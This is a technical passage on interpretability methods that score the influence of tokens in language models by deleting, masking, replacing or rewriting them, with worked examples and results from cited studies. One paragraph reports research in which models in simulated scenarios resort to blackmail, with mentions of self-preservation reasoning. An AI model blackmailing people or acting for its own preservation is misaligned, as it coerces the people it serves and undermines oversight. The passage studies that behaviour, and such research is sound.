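In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) deleted single tokens from yes-or-no questions about cause and probability. The questions came from CLadder, a program that generates them from templates. They ran GPT-5.2 on each question 100 times with the text intact and 100 times after each deletion. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" cut accuracy from 100 percent to about zero.

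Sampling noise can't explain a change that large, since the standard error of a percentage from 100 runs is at most 5 points. The measurement is reliable, but it may not measure how much GPT-5.2 relied on "hard". The model might have used the word as a superficial cue, or the fragment "-working" might have disturbed its processing of the question, and the result would be the same in either case. Outside researchers can't run the gap-keeping control on a closed model, but they could try replacing "hard-working" with a synonym.

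On a nearly identical question, GPT-5.2 answered correctly in 8 percent of runs, and deleting any one of many different tokens raised accuracy to nearly 100 percent. This suggests brittleness, because when so many deletions have the same effect, the information in any one token is unlikely to be the cause.

Clarke and colleagues interpret these swings as a sign that the model exploits superficial patterns in the questions. Their larger deletions support that conclusion better. Removing the background conditions and causal description that a formal solution requires lowered five leading models' accuracy by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Even without probabilities needed to calculate the answer, the models scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Unfamiliar input can easily make a model fail, but it's much harder to see how it could produce correct answers. The remaining text must have contained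 usable clues, although these experiments don't identify which tokens supplied them.

### When two words carry the same information

Leave-one-out has another limit that would remain even if every shortened text were in-distribution for the model. The film review's two words of praise, "great" and "liked", show how large it can be. Suppose their earlier deletion scores of 0.8 and 1.2 were both drops in the margin, and that deleting both words leaves almost no preference for "positive".

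| Text | Margin | Fall from intact |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4.0 | – |
| Without "great" | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Without "liked" | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Without either | 0.2 | 3.8 |

The separate effects add up to 2.0, but the joint effect is 3.8. If one word of praise were enough for the full margin, each word would score zero and the pair would still score 3.8. The zero would correctly measure the effect of deleting only "great", but it wouldn't show that the model ignored the word.

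Shapley values divide the joint effect between the two words. "Great" adds 2.6 to the margin when "liked" is absent and 0.8 when it is present, for an average of 1.7. "Liked" adds 3.0 and 1.2, for an average of 2.1, and the two averages sum to 3.8. Deleting each pair of tokens in turn would also expose the redundancy, but a prompt of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs.

Words can also depend on each other. In "not bad", deleting either word could remove the mild praise, so the effects of the two single deletions could add up to more than the effect of deleting both words together.

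Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned*, tested how well single-token effects add up in Llama-3.2-3B, using 200 mathematics problems with worked answers. They altered random sets of 2 to 32 prompt tokens and compared the joint effect on each answer token with the sum of the separate effects. Their error measure divides the total absolute difference between the two by their combined size:

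$$E = \frac{\sum_j |\text{joint}_j - \text{sum}_j|}{\sum_j |\text{joint}_j| + \sum_j |\text{sum}_j|}$$

It runs from 0, for perfect agreement, to 1. The invented review would score 1.8/5.8, or 0.31.

| | 2 tokens altered | 32 tokens altered |
|---|---|---|
| Error $E$ | 0.213 | 0.619 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.906 | 0.525 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.795 | 0.481 |
| Overlap of the top quarter of answer tokens | 0.820 | 0.601 |

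Single-token effects therefore predict the effect of changing two tokens fairly well, but they predict the size of the effect poorly when many tokens change at once. They still contain some information about the order, since the overlap for 32 tokens is well above the 0.25 expected by chance.

These figures apply only loosely to deletion. Wu and colleagues replaced tokens to keep the length constant, and they measured a change in training gradients, not in the model's output. Their error measure also doesn't show whether the sum was too large or too small, so it can't distinguish redundancy from dependence. When they altered 32 tokens, part of the error may have come from the unfamiliar input. The two-token sets were random and would seldom have paired words as redundant as "great" and "liked", so the error for such pairs could be considerably higher than 0.213.

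## Blanking a token while keeping its place

Deleting a token shifts every later token, so an analyst can instead keep the token's position and remove or hide its content. The usual choices are to replace the token with a mask token or another special token (the unknown-word or padding token), set its embedding to zero, or stop other positions from attending to it. After any of these edits, "The film was great, I really liked it" still has nine positions, and "liked" is still in the eighth.

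Replacing a token with a mask token, another special token or a zero embedding still leaves a vector in its position, which the layers process like any other vector. The measured influence therefore includes this vector's effect on the output. Attention masking avoids that problem but still redistributes attention among the remaining tokens.

### Mask tokens before and after fine-tuning

How familiar a mask token is depends on the model's training. BERT's developers replaced roughly one token in eight with it during pretraining, so the nine-token film review with one mask is close to ordinary pretraining text, but a review with half its words masked is not.

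Fine-tuning makes the mask token less familiar to a classifier, because developers usually fine-tune on unmasked sentences. Hase and colleagues therefore count an input to a fine-tuned model as out-of-distribution if it falls outside the fine-tuning data, even if pretraining included similar text. This definition may be too strict, because a lightly fine-tuned model could still respond to mask tokens much as it did before.

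Most autoregressive models have no mask token. An analyst can add one to the vocabulary, but its embedding will be arbitrary and untrained. The alternative is a plain-text placeholder, such as the string "UNKWORDS" that Sridhar and colleagues used to replace words for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A tokenizer will probably split such a string into several tokens, which may shift the positions of later tokens and have associations of their own, so in practice this is closer to replacing a word than to blanking it.

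### Unknown and padding tokens

BERT's tokenizer uses an unknown-word token for text it can't build from its vocabulary. If this token occurs often enough in training, it gets a usable embedding, but one that reflects the contexts where it appeared, such as text with rare scripts or symbols. RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, and many current models have byte-level tokenizers that can encode any text. These almost never need an unknown-word token, so if the vocabulary includes one, its embedding may have had little or no training.

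Padding tokens bring the texts in a batch to the same length. Developers normally set the attention mask so that real tokens do not attend to padding, and the model learns little about it. If an analyst replaces "great" with a padding token and leaves attention switched on, later tokens will attend to a vector that the model did not use in training. If the software masks padding automatically, the replacement amounts to attention masking. Many people who run autoregressive models reuse the end-of-text token as padding, and in the middle of a review that token could make the model treat "I really liked it" as the start of a new document.

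### A zero embedding in the first layer

A zero embedding looks like the purest blank, but a transformer doesn't treat zero as "nothing here". Many current models begin each layer by rescaling every position's vector to a standard size:

$$\text{norm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2 + \epsilon}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of components in the vector, $g$ is a learned scale for each component, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Normalization leaves a zero vector unchanged. The layer then multiplies the normalized vector by learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. The query of one position and the key of another determine the attention score between them, and the attended position contributes its value. For a zero vector, all three are zero unless the model adds constants at this step, as Qwen2 does.

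A zero key gives the blank an attention score of 0, and since $e^0$ is 1, the blank still receives attention after the softmax. Suppose a head scores three tokens 2, 0 and −3, so the third gets 0.6 percent of the attention. Blanking the third token raises its score to 0 and its share of the attention to 10.7 percent. Because its value is zero, that share contributes nothing, and the contributions of the other two tokens shrink by about a tenth, even though the blanked token had received almost no attention before the edit.

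The blanked position doesn't stay empty either. Its query is zero, so its scores for itself and every earlier token are 0, and it attends to them equally. If "great" is blanked and no start token precedes the text, the position averages the values of "The", "film" and "was" with its own zero value. The next normalization divides that average by its own size, so even a small average is scaled up to the standard size. Later tokens can then attend to a normal-sized vector that doesn't resemble any word.

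The first token behaves differently because the causal mask lets it attend only to itself. In a model with no added constants, a zero embedding in that position stays zero through every layer. If the model uses its first text token as an attention sink, blanking that token removes the sink, much as deleting it would.

In BERT and other models that add a position vector to each word embedding, zeroing the word embedding leaves only the position vector. Normalization then enlarges it to the size of a complete word vector. For example, a position vector with components 0.1 and −0.1 becomes 1 and −1 before the model applies its learned scale.

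*Language Modeling with Learned Meta-Tokens* (2025) tests the effect of a leftover position in models whose text includes extra "meta-tokens". The experiment zeroed the meta-tokens' embeddings, their position information, or both. In one model with added position vectors, accuracy on a list-recall task was 100 percent with the meta-tokens intact, 17.4 percent with only their embeddings zeroed, and 59.7 percent with both zeroed. Zeroing both removes at least as much information, so lost information can't explain why zeroing the embeddings alone did more damage.

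The same pattern appeared in all three models with added position vectors, on list recall and on a counting task. It mostly disappeared with rotary encoding, where zeroing both did more damage in four of six comparisons. The models had learned to depend on these tokens, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary words. But the results show that a zero embedding with its position kept is not a neutral input. Herasimchyk and colleagues used this operation on ten models to validate their theory.

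### Hiding a token from attention

Attention masking leaves the token's embedding alone and prevents the other positions from drawing on it. Suppose a position gives three tokens weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the analyst hides the first. The remaining weights scale up as they do after a deletion:

$$\frac{0.3}{1-0.5} = 0.6, \qquad \frac{0.2}{1-0.5} = 0.4$$

Hase and colleagues hide a token by multiplying the attention weights by a mask of zeros and ones and then rescaling them. Setting the token's attention score to minus infinity before the softmax has the same effect.

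If the attention mask hides the token in every layer and head, no other position receives anything from it. The results at those other positions are the same as from deleting the token and keeping the gap in the position indices, which was the control for deletion. Attention masking therefore avoids the strange vector that a zero embedding creates, but it still breaks the grammar and redistributes attention, as deletion does. The two methods are not equivalent if the analyst reads the output from the hidden position, or if a classifier averages the vectors of all positions.

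Hiding a token that serves as an attention sink redistributes the most attention, but a token may be a sink in only some of a model's layers. According to *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, the first position is a sink in full-attention layers but not in layers of the same model that limit attention to a sliding window of recent tokens.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* uses attention masking as its ground truth for Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a DeepSeek reasoning model. The procedure applies 32 random masks to each of 2,000 training examples, for a total of 64,000 runs. Each mask hides each part of the input independently with probability one half, in all layers and heads, and the procedure records the probability of the original response. The method then learns how much weight to give each attention head when predicting the effects of masking. Masking produces both the training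 labels and the test scores, so any artifact regular enough to learn will improve the method's score. The predictions may be excellent for context pruning, which also removes large parts of the input, and still be wrong about how much the model relies on each part.

### Hiding a token in one layer only

Masking a token in a single late layer takes much less computation, because the analyst can reuse the results from the layers below. But by that layer, later positions have already taken in some of the token's information, and the mask does not remove it.

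For example, in the first layer of a two-layer model, "liked" attends to "great" with a weight of 0.3. In the second layer, the position that produces the verdict attends to "liked" with a weight of 0.5. If the analyst hides "great" only in the second layer, information from "great" can still reach the verdict through "liked". Attention rollout multiplies the weights along this route, which gives 0.15. Hiding "great" in both layers would block the route.

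In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) divided the chains of thought of four reasoning models into units, such as sentences, and estimated how much each unit affected the log-probability of later ones. Their main method removes units from the text and runs the whole model again. They also tried a method that needs less compute. It sets a unit's attention weights to zero in one block of the model, rescales the others, and sends the result to the output through a short path that skips any blocks in between. They note that this method ignores how removing a unit would change the keys and values of later units.

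Wei and colleagues scored each method by removing the units it ranked highest, up to 20 percent of the total, and measuring how far the log-probability of the target unit fell. A larger area under the resulting curve means a better ranking. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, ranking units by removing them from the text gave areas of 139 to 231, depending on the model. Ranking them by hiding them in one block gave only 58 to 107, even with the best block found. Training the short path on a few examples raised the area from 87 to 111 for one model but slightly lowered it for the other three.

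Leftover information probably explains part of this gap, but the design can't separate it from two other causes. Skipping the later blocks is itself a crude approximation, and the score is higher when results agree with those from removing the text, the operation the main method uses. The safest conclusion is that masking attention in one block is a poor substitute for removing the text.

### A five-way comparison from 2021

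Hase and colleagues compared five of these operations on BERT and RoBERTa to see which disturbs a model most. They used ten random seeds for each model on each of two datasets. The SNLI task is to identify how two sentences relate logically, and the SST-2 task is to decide whether a film-review sentence is positive. The researchers removed a random 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens and measured accuracy as a proxy for how familiar the altered input was to the model.

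The operations were masking attention to the tokens, replacing them with the mask token or the zero vector, deleting them, and marginalizing over them. Marginalizing meant filling the gaps with likely words from a masked language model and combining the classifier's predictions over ten fillings.

Attention masking and the mask token did best. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-best operation by up to 1.61 points for BERT and up to 5.48 for RoBERTa. The zero vector was up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token for BERT on SST-2, and marginalizing was often more than 10 points worse than the best operation. Hase and colleagues recommended attention masking or the mask token for models without special training on altered inputs.

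The result for marginalizing is hard to interpret, partly because Hase and colleagues tested it on fewer altered copies of each text. For every other operation, they altered each text ten times with different random removals and took the majority prediction. Marginalizing was over ten times slower, so they altered each text only once. With 80 percent of the tokens removed, one copy keeps 20 percent of the text, but ten copies together keep about 89 percent ($1 - 0.8^{10}$), so the majority vote could explain much of the gap.

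Accuracy is also the wrong test for this operation, because it can fall even when the input is fluent and familiar. Suppose the masked model fills the gap in "The film was ___" with "terrible". The classifier predicts "negative", which is correct for the sentence it received but counts as an error because the original label was "positive". Plausible filler can add evidence against the original label, whereas a mask token or a zero vector adds no words.

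The proxy works better for comparing the other four operations. They remove the same proportion of tokens and add no words, so a large difference in accuracy is unlikely to come from lost information. The zero vector's deficit of up to 10.45 points is therefore good evidence of an artifact, and it fits how a leftover position vector behaves in these models. Deletion differs slightly because it also hides where tokens were removed.

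High accuracy is weaker evidence that an input resembles the model's training data, because a model can keep its answer on text that is nothing like that data. Feng and colleagues found this when they cut questions down to a word or two. The tests were also more severe than leave-one-out, which removes one token at a time. Texts in both datasets average about 24 tokens, so even the mildest condition removed about five at once.

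### A newer test on Llama

BERT and RoBERTa are old models, and their masked pretraining may have favoured the mask token. Sridhar and colleagues compared three operations on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using two sets of medical exam questions. They altered up to 90 percent of the words and measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the frequencies of the predicted answers for altered and intact questions. The divergence is zero when the frequencies are identical.

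| Operation | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| "UNKWORDS" placeholder | 0.161 | 0.189 |
| Deletion | 0.150 | 0.259 |
| Attention masking | 0.027 | 0.140 |

Attention masking skewed the answers least on both sets, in line with the 2021 comparison. Its advantage was large on MedQA but modest on MedMCQA, and the other two operations ranked differently on the two sets. A shift towards one answer is only one kind of artifact, and an operation could still distort the scores of individual tokens while leaving the overall answer frequencies unchanged.

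Models with built-in support for missing inputs can still give skewed results. In the same study, XGBoost, a method for tables of numbers that accepts missing values directly, gave more skewed predictions on two medical datasets when it handled the missing values itself than when they were replaced with averages.

### Masking until the answer changes

Artifacts can also mislead an analyst who compares models. Analysts compute one common score by ranking a text's tokens by importance, masking them one after another starting with the most important, and recording when the model changes its answer. A model that changes its answer early gets a high "fidelity" score, and some researchers have treated a higher score as a sign that a model is easier to interpret.

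Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, tested this on eight classifiers, a BERT and a RoBERTa for each of four datasets. They ranked tokens by integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, and replaced the ranked tokens with the unknown-word token. Fidelity is one minus the average share of tokens they had to replace. F1 measures how well a classifier performs on intact text. Each cell gives BERT first and RoBERTa second.

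| Dataset | F1 | Fidelity | Texts whose answer never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 91.0 / 92.0 | 49.1 / 45.5 | 35.0% / 35.5% |
| Toxic Wikipedia comments | 90.3 / 90.7 | 30.4 / 11.8 | 9.0% / 86.0% |
| Civil Comments (toxicity) | 83.6 / 83.0 | 10.3 / 5.0 | 88.0% / 94.0% |
| Climate-change tweets | 65.0 / 74.6 | 67.8 / 72.2 | 5.5% / 14.0% |

On the Wikipedia comments, the two models classify intact text almost equally well, yet BERT's fidelity is more than twice as high. About 91 percent of the comments in the validation set are harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment should rarely make it toxic, so RoBERTa's stable predictions may be correct. BERT's prediction changed on 91 percent of the texts. If the sample had the same balance as the validation set, BERT must have labelled most of the harmless comments toxic at some point during masking, and its higher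 score probably comes from those errors rather than from BERT being easier to interpret.

Crothers and colleagues tested a classifier on the film-review excerpt "The beautiful images and solemn words", which it gave a 99.1 percent probability of being positive. The probability fell to 71.7 percent when they masked "beautiful", "images" and "solemn", but rose to 94.8 percent when they masked everything except "words". Deleting those words instead of masking them gave 94.6 percent. This classifier apparently tends to predict "positive" when it has almost no evidence, so masking could overstate the importance of negative words, as in the first training run of the $f(\text{MASK})$ example.

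Crothers and colleagues also looked for the shift inside the models by averaging the second-last layer's vectors over all positions in a text and comparing these averages before and after masking. As masking increased, the averages moved away from those of intact texts and became more like each other. Two masks were enough to move the average for a film review of about 12 tokens far from those of intact reviews, but a couple of masks had little effect on Wikipedia comments of about 97 tokens.

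Some of this movement comes from the averaging itself, since two masks make up a sixth of a 12-token average and would change it even in a model that handled masks perfectly. Crothers and colleagues infer that the shift may cause the changes of answer, but did not test this by altering the internal vectors directly. The comparison between models is also weaker because RoBERTa's byte-level tokenizer would hardly ever have produced the unknown-word token in training, whereas BERT's sometimes did.

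They advise against using such scores to compare models, but consider them meaningful for comparing explanations of the same model. Even then, an explanation method can get a high score by picking the tokens whose masking disturbs the model most, whether or not the model relied on the information in them.

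## Replacing a token with another token

A replacement puts an ordinary word where deletion leaves a gap and blanking leaves an odd vector. If the new word has as many tokens as the old one, all the other tokens keep their positions. However, deletion and blanking are meant to show what would happen if "great" were absent from the film review, while replacing it with "dull" shows what would happen if the review said "dull" instead.

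In the invented scores, replacing "great" with "dull" lowered the margin from 4.0 to 1.4. Suppose replacing it with "good" lowers the margin only to 3.6. The measured influence of "great" is then 2.6 or 0.4, depending on the new word. Each figure is correct for its own replacement, but neither is the effect of removing "great". *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) defines sensitivity as the expected change in the output divided by the size of the change to the token. Dividing this way would narrow the gap, since "dull" is further from "great" in meaning than "good". But it requires a numerical distance between words, and the choice of distance affects how the tokens rank.

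### Random words and words of the same class

The simplest replacement is a token drawn at random from the vocabulary. It is rarely the same as the original token, but it usually fits the context badly. It also has its own meaning. One draw might be "awful" and the next "superb", so a single draw gives a noisy measurement, and Jin and colleagues average the absolute effects of two draws.

They also draw replacements only from tokens of the same class. Their synthetic prompts contain a list of records such as "river: M" and a question about which letter goes with a given word. They replace a letter with an unused letter, a key word with an unused key word and a filler word with another filler word. Changing "M" to an unused letter gives another valid prompt of the same kind. But if the question is about "river", changing that word leaves a question about a record that isn't in the prompt.

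The measured output also helps, because it is the logit margin of the original answer over a contrast letter that never appears as a value in the prompt. Replacing "M" with "Q" should raise the logit of "Q", but that logit is not part of the margin, so the score mostly reflects lost support for "M".

Words in ordinary prose don't fall into such clear classes. For questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, Jin and colleagues chose random replacement words that matched the originals only in capitalization. Replacing a verb with a random lower-case word will usually make the sentence ungrammatical, so these scores can contain much the same artifact as scores from deletion.

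### Averaging over words that fit

A language model can propose replacements that suit the context. *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) applies this to six autoregressive GPT and OPT models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. The method replaces a random 30 percent of the tokens with predictions from RoBERTa and records how far the probability of the model's next token falls. It then raises or lowers the importance scores of the chosen tokens accordingly, and repeats. All the chosen tokens get the same update, even one that RoBERTa happens to replace with itself, which can't have contributed to the change in probability.

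Zhao and Shan report that the method was consistently more faithful than seven common alternatives. However, they tested faithfulness by zeroing random parts of the token embeddings, which is a different removal operation with its own artifacts.

Instead of using one proposal, an analyst can average over many. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, weight each candidate word by its probability in context. With $x_{-j}$ for the text without token $j$, and $x_{j \to w}$ for the text with word $w$ in that place, the influence is

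$$I_j = f(x) - \sum_w p(w \mid x_{-j})\, f(x_{j \to w})$$

BERT computes the probabilities $p$ from the text with a mask token in position $j$. Kim and colleagues average the classifier's probability for its answer and then compare log odds, but the plain difference is enough to illustrate the idea.

For example, a classifier gave the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 97.9 percent probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered that to 89.0 percent, a suspiciously large effect for a comma. Replacing the comma with "not" lowered the probability to 45.7 percent, but BERT gave "not" a probability of only 0.002 in that position, so it barely affects the average over possible replacements.

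Averaging over BERT's full vocabulary would take 30,522 runs of the classifier, one for each entry. Kim and colleagues kept only candidates with a probability above one in 100,000. That left an average of 791 candidates per token, and the resulting scores correlated at 0.9999 with those from the full vocabulary.

Cutting the tail did little harm there, but the candidate list can matter a lot. Suppose the proposals for "great" in the film review are "great" itself with probability 0.5, "good" with 0.4 and "dull" with 0.1. These probabilities are invented, as are the margins of 4.0, 3.6 and 1.4.

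| Candidates | Weights | Average margin | Influence of "great" |
|---|---|---|---|
| great, good, dull | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 3.58 | 0.42 |
| great, good | 0.56, 0.44 | 3.82 | 0.18 |
| good, dull | 0.8, 0.2 | 3.16 | 0.84 |
| good, dull, equally weighted | 0.5, 0.5 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| dull | 1 | 1.40 | 2.60 |

The model and the review are the same in every row, yet the largest score is more than 14 times the smallest.

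BERT's idea of a likely word may not match that of the model under study. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid the second model. An autoregressive model doesn't directly give the probability of a word in the middle of a text, but Bayes' rule recovers it from probabilities the model does give:

$$p(w \mid \text{before}, \text{after}) = \frac{p(w \mid \text{before})\; p(\text{after} \mid \text{before}, w)}{\sum_v p(v \mid \text{before})\; p(\text{after} \mid \text{before}, v)}$$

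"Dull" may be quite likely after "The film was", but "I really liked it" is unlikely after "The film was dull", so the product of the two probabilities is small. The influence of a token is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the model's response given the full prompt and its weighted average probability over the candidates. The weights now come from probabilities the measured model itself assigns, but each candidate word requires its own run over the rest of the prompt and the response.

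### When the proposals restore the original word

In the first row of the table, half the weight goes to "great" itself, which changes nothing. If $p_0$ is the probability of the original word and $\bar f$ is the weighted average output over the other candidates, the formula becomes

$$I_j = (1 - p_0)\,\bigl(f(x) - \bar f\,\bigr)$$

When $p_0 = 0.5$, the influence is half of the 0.84 that "good" and "dull" give without "great". When $p_0 = 0.98$, it is only 0.02 times 0.84. Shilpika and colleagues' score is similarly capped at $\log(1/p_0)$, which is 0.69 when $p_0 = 0.5$ and 0.02 when $p_0 = 0.98$.

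*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) measured how often BERT's first choice for a masked word was the original word. This happened for 49 percent of words in film-review sentences, 59 percent in sentence pairs for logical inference, and 65 percent in reading-comprehension passages of about 300 tokens. In these cases, BERT gave the original word an average probability of 0.81 to 0.86, so even a decisive word would keep less than a fifth of its effect. The proportion was highest for the longest texts, where BERT has more context to guess from, which suggests that the method would work less well on long prompts.

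Pham and colleagues give the example "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff". BERT restores "hot" with a probability of 0.9997, so the word would score close to zero even if a classifier based its whole answer on it. When they randomized the classifier's last layer three times, the scores of "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero each time.

Across the film reviews, randomizing the layer changed the sign of 62 percent of the marginalized scores, compared with 71 percent of the deletion scores. Most marginalized scores therefore depend on the classifier, but less than deletion scores do.

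The near-zero score for "hot" correctly measures how little information the word adds to its context, but it can badly underestimate how much the model relies on the word. Near-synonyms cause a milder version of this problem, because replacing "great" with "good" keeps most of the meaning.

This also weakens some of the evidence for the method. Kim and colleagues found that words tagged as neutral in film reviews had an average score of 0.053 under marginalization and 0.175 under zeroing, and they took the lower figure as a success. But many neutral words, such as articles and prepositions, are easy to guess, and the formula gives those low scores whatever the classifier does with them. Similarly, after they trained BERT further on film reviews, the score of "film" in one example fell from 0.256 to 0.007. A model trained on many film reviews should be better at guessing "film", so the fall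 may be weak evidence about the classifier.

The main comparison by Kim and colleagues had another weakness. They ranked the words in each text, replaced the top-ranked ones with words generated by BERT, and measured how quickly the classifier's confidence fell. Pham and colleagues repeated the test on film reviews and added a version that deletes the words instead of replacing them. Each figure is an area under the confidence curve, and a lower figure is better.

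| Words ranked by | Test replaces words | Test deletes words |
|---|---|---|
| Marginalization | 0.492 | 0.473 |
| Deletion | 0.507 | 0.424 |

Deletion and marginalization each produce the ranking that scores best on tests using the same operation. On tests that Pham and colleagues considered free of this bias, including remove-and-retrain and agreement with words that people had highlighted, they found no evidence that marginalization was better than deletion. Agreement with people is weak evidence that a ranking shows which words the model relies on, because the model may rely on different words than people do.

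They also argue that deleting one word does too little damage to need a remedy. Deletion lowered their classifiers' accuracy by 1.1 to 4.9 points, compared with 0.2 to 4.9 points when BERT replaced the word. But the margin can change a lot even when accuracy changes little. Their classifiers were also BERT models fine-tuned for each task, and fine-tuned models seem to tolerate edits unusually well.

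Replacement helped when many words were missing. LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many damaged copies of a text, removes about half the words from each copy. Removing that many words lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. Filling the gaps with words proposed by BERT ranked the words in film reviews slightly but consistently better, as judged by remove-and-retrain.

### Unfamiliar words or uninformative ones

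Choosing a replacement therefore involves a tradeoff, since random words tend to be unfamiliar in context and likely words remove little information. Leaving the original word out of the average does not fully solve this problem. For "hot" in the balloon sentence, BERT's next choice is "compressed", with a probability of 0.0001. After rescaling, the score would be based on sentences about compressed air balloons, the kind of text that marginalization was meant to avoid.

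Pham and colleagues reject this remedy because the other candidates have a total probability of about zero. That is true of "hot" but not in general. Even among the words that BERT guessed correctly, the other candidates held 14 to 19 percent of the probability on average, so a score that excludes the original token may be usable for these words.

The conflict is worst where the context fixes the word. It nearly disappears for a letter in one of Jin and colleagues' records, because any other letter would fit the rest of the prompt equally well. The same is often true of names, dates and quantities in ordinary text. An analyst can distinguish these cases by reporting $p_0$ next to each score. Shilpika and colleagues do something similar by computing the entropy of the candidate distribution, which measures how open the choice of word was. If the entropy is high and the candidates differ in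 meaning, a low score is reasonable evidence that the model made little use of the token. A low score doesn't show whether the model relied on the token if the entropy is near zero.

### Rewriting a text until the answer changes

A fluent rewrite that supports a different answer can also keep the text familiar without restoring the original. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh built such a test for autoregressive models to compare attribution methods, which score each token's importance.

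The researchers first trained three editor models: Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-2.8B and GPT-J-6B. Each training example contained a text with 5 to 50 percent of its tokens masked, the text's label, and then the complete original, so the editor learned to fill gaps in a way that suits a given label. To test an attribution method, they masked the 10 percent of tokens that it ranked highest and gave the editor the masked text with the measured model's second most likely label. If the rewrite didn't change the measured model's answer, they masked another 10 percent of the tokens, up to a limit of 50 percent. They judged a method better if it needed less masking to change the answer.

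They used the probability test described earlier to check familiarity, with 200 original texts as the reference. For the instruction-tuned Gemma-2b, the results on short film reviews depended heavily on the edit. The ranges cover six attribution methods.

| Edit | Altered reviews out-of-distribution |
|---|---|
| Rewriting by Pythia-1.4B | 0.7–1.7% |
| Rewriting by Pythia-2.8B | 0.8–2.6% |
| Rewriting by GPT-J-6B | 5.2–10.9% |
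| Deletion | 19.9–83.8% |
| Attention masking | 62.6–80.9% |
| Unknown-word token | 97.3–100% |

Deleting tokens selected by gradient norm left about 20 percent of the shortened reviews out-of-distribution, compared with 84 percent for tokens selected by gradients multiplied by the embeddings. This is a problem for comparing attribution methods by deletion, because the methods are tested on very different amounts of out-of-distribution text.

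Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh then ranked the attribution methods on each review and compared the rankings that different edits produced. For a Gemma-2b fine-tuned on the reviews, all the edits gave similar rankings. For the instruction-tuned version, the three editors' rankings still agreed with each other, but the rankings from the remaining edits agreed poorly with the editors' and with one another. They attribute the disagreement to out-of-distribution inputs, which fits the table. The agreement among editors is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three were trained on the same task in the same way and could share the same biases.

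The rewrites also measure more than the influence of the original tokens, because some of their success comes from what the editor adds. An editor that knows the target label looks for persuasive words to insert and can replace a neutral word with a damning one. When the tokens to replace were chosen at random, the smallest editor still changed the fine-tuned model's answer on 22.5 percent of the film reviews. Choosing them by gradient norm raised that to 67.5 percent, so the choice of tokens clearly matters.

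On the instruction-tuned model, the differences were small. The best method needed to mask 40.8 percent of the tokens on average, compared with 44.8 percent for random choice. On a set of news articles, no method consistently beat random choice. This could mean that the attribution methods are poor for such models, or that the test barely distinguishes between them when most rewrites fail.

*A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compared five ways of rewriting texts to change a BERT classifier's answer. Rewrites by large language models read naturally but often left the answer unchanged. Older methods that use the classifier's internals to swap words changed it more reliably.

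### Replacing sentences in a chain of thought

A reasoning model can generate its own replacements because it wrote the original text. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) cut a chain of thought just before a sentence and let the model continue 100 times. They compared the answers with those from continuations that kept the sentence. Because a new sentence can restore the content that was removed, they counted only continuations whose new sentence differed enough in meaning from the original, with the similarity threshold set at the median for their data.

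This is the sentence-level version of leaving the original word out, with the advantage that the model itself wrote every alternative. The same conflict leads to a shortage of data here, because calculations and restatements of the problem seldom came out differently. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates become unreliable with fewer than about ten usable continuations. The measurement also covers everything the model writes after the change, so it is broader than a sentence's influence on a single next token.

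In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether replacement text has a different effect when the model itself generated it. In simulated scenarios where models may resort to blackmail, they inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar thoughts into the chain of thought. Some sentences were handwritten or taken from other chains of thought, and others were ones the model had generated at that same point. The handwritten and borrowed sentences changed the blackmail rate little, while the model's own had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail.

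An unfamiliar edit can therefore make influence look too small as well as too large. The handwritten and borrowed sentences had no visible effect on the nearby reasoning in about a quarter of the blackmail cases, compared with 11 percent for the model's own sentences. Familiarity may not fully explain this difference, because a sentence written for its exact context can also be more specific, and so carry more information, than a general remark about ethics.

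Macar and colleagues also found that after a replacement, the model often writes the same idea again a few sentences later. They therefore also measured importance using only the continuations in which the idea never came back. By this measure, sentences that set out a plan had the largest effect on blackmail, and sentences about self-preservation had almost none. The result for plans is partly built into the measure, because a chain of thought that never mentions a plan to blackmail anyone is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever steered the model away from it.

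## Removing tokens and retraining the model

Deletion, blanking and replacement alter the text but leave the model unchanged. Retraining also changes the model, by making altered text its normal training data. The best-known version is ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker and colleagues designed for images because of the distribution shift described earlier.

### From a ranking to an accuracy curve

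Applied to film reviews, ROAR works as follows.

1. Train a classifier on intact reviews. Use the importance method under test to score every token in every review, in both the training set and the test set.
2. In each review, remove the tokens with the highest scores, for example the top 10 percent.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered training reviews, with their original labels, and record its accuracy on the altered test reviews.
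4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with larger shares removed, using the original scores each time.
5. Do the same with randomly chosen tokens. The method passes if its removals lower accuracy more than random ones do.

Hooker and colleagues replaced 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of the pixels with the average colour. Because training runs differ, they trained five networks on each altered dataset. With 18 methods, three image collections and two versions of the test, they needed 540 altered datasets and therefore 2,700 networks.

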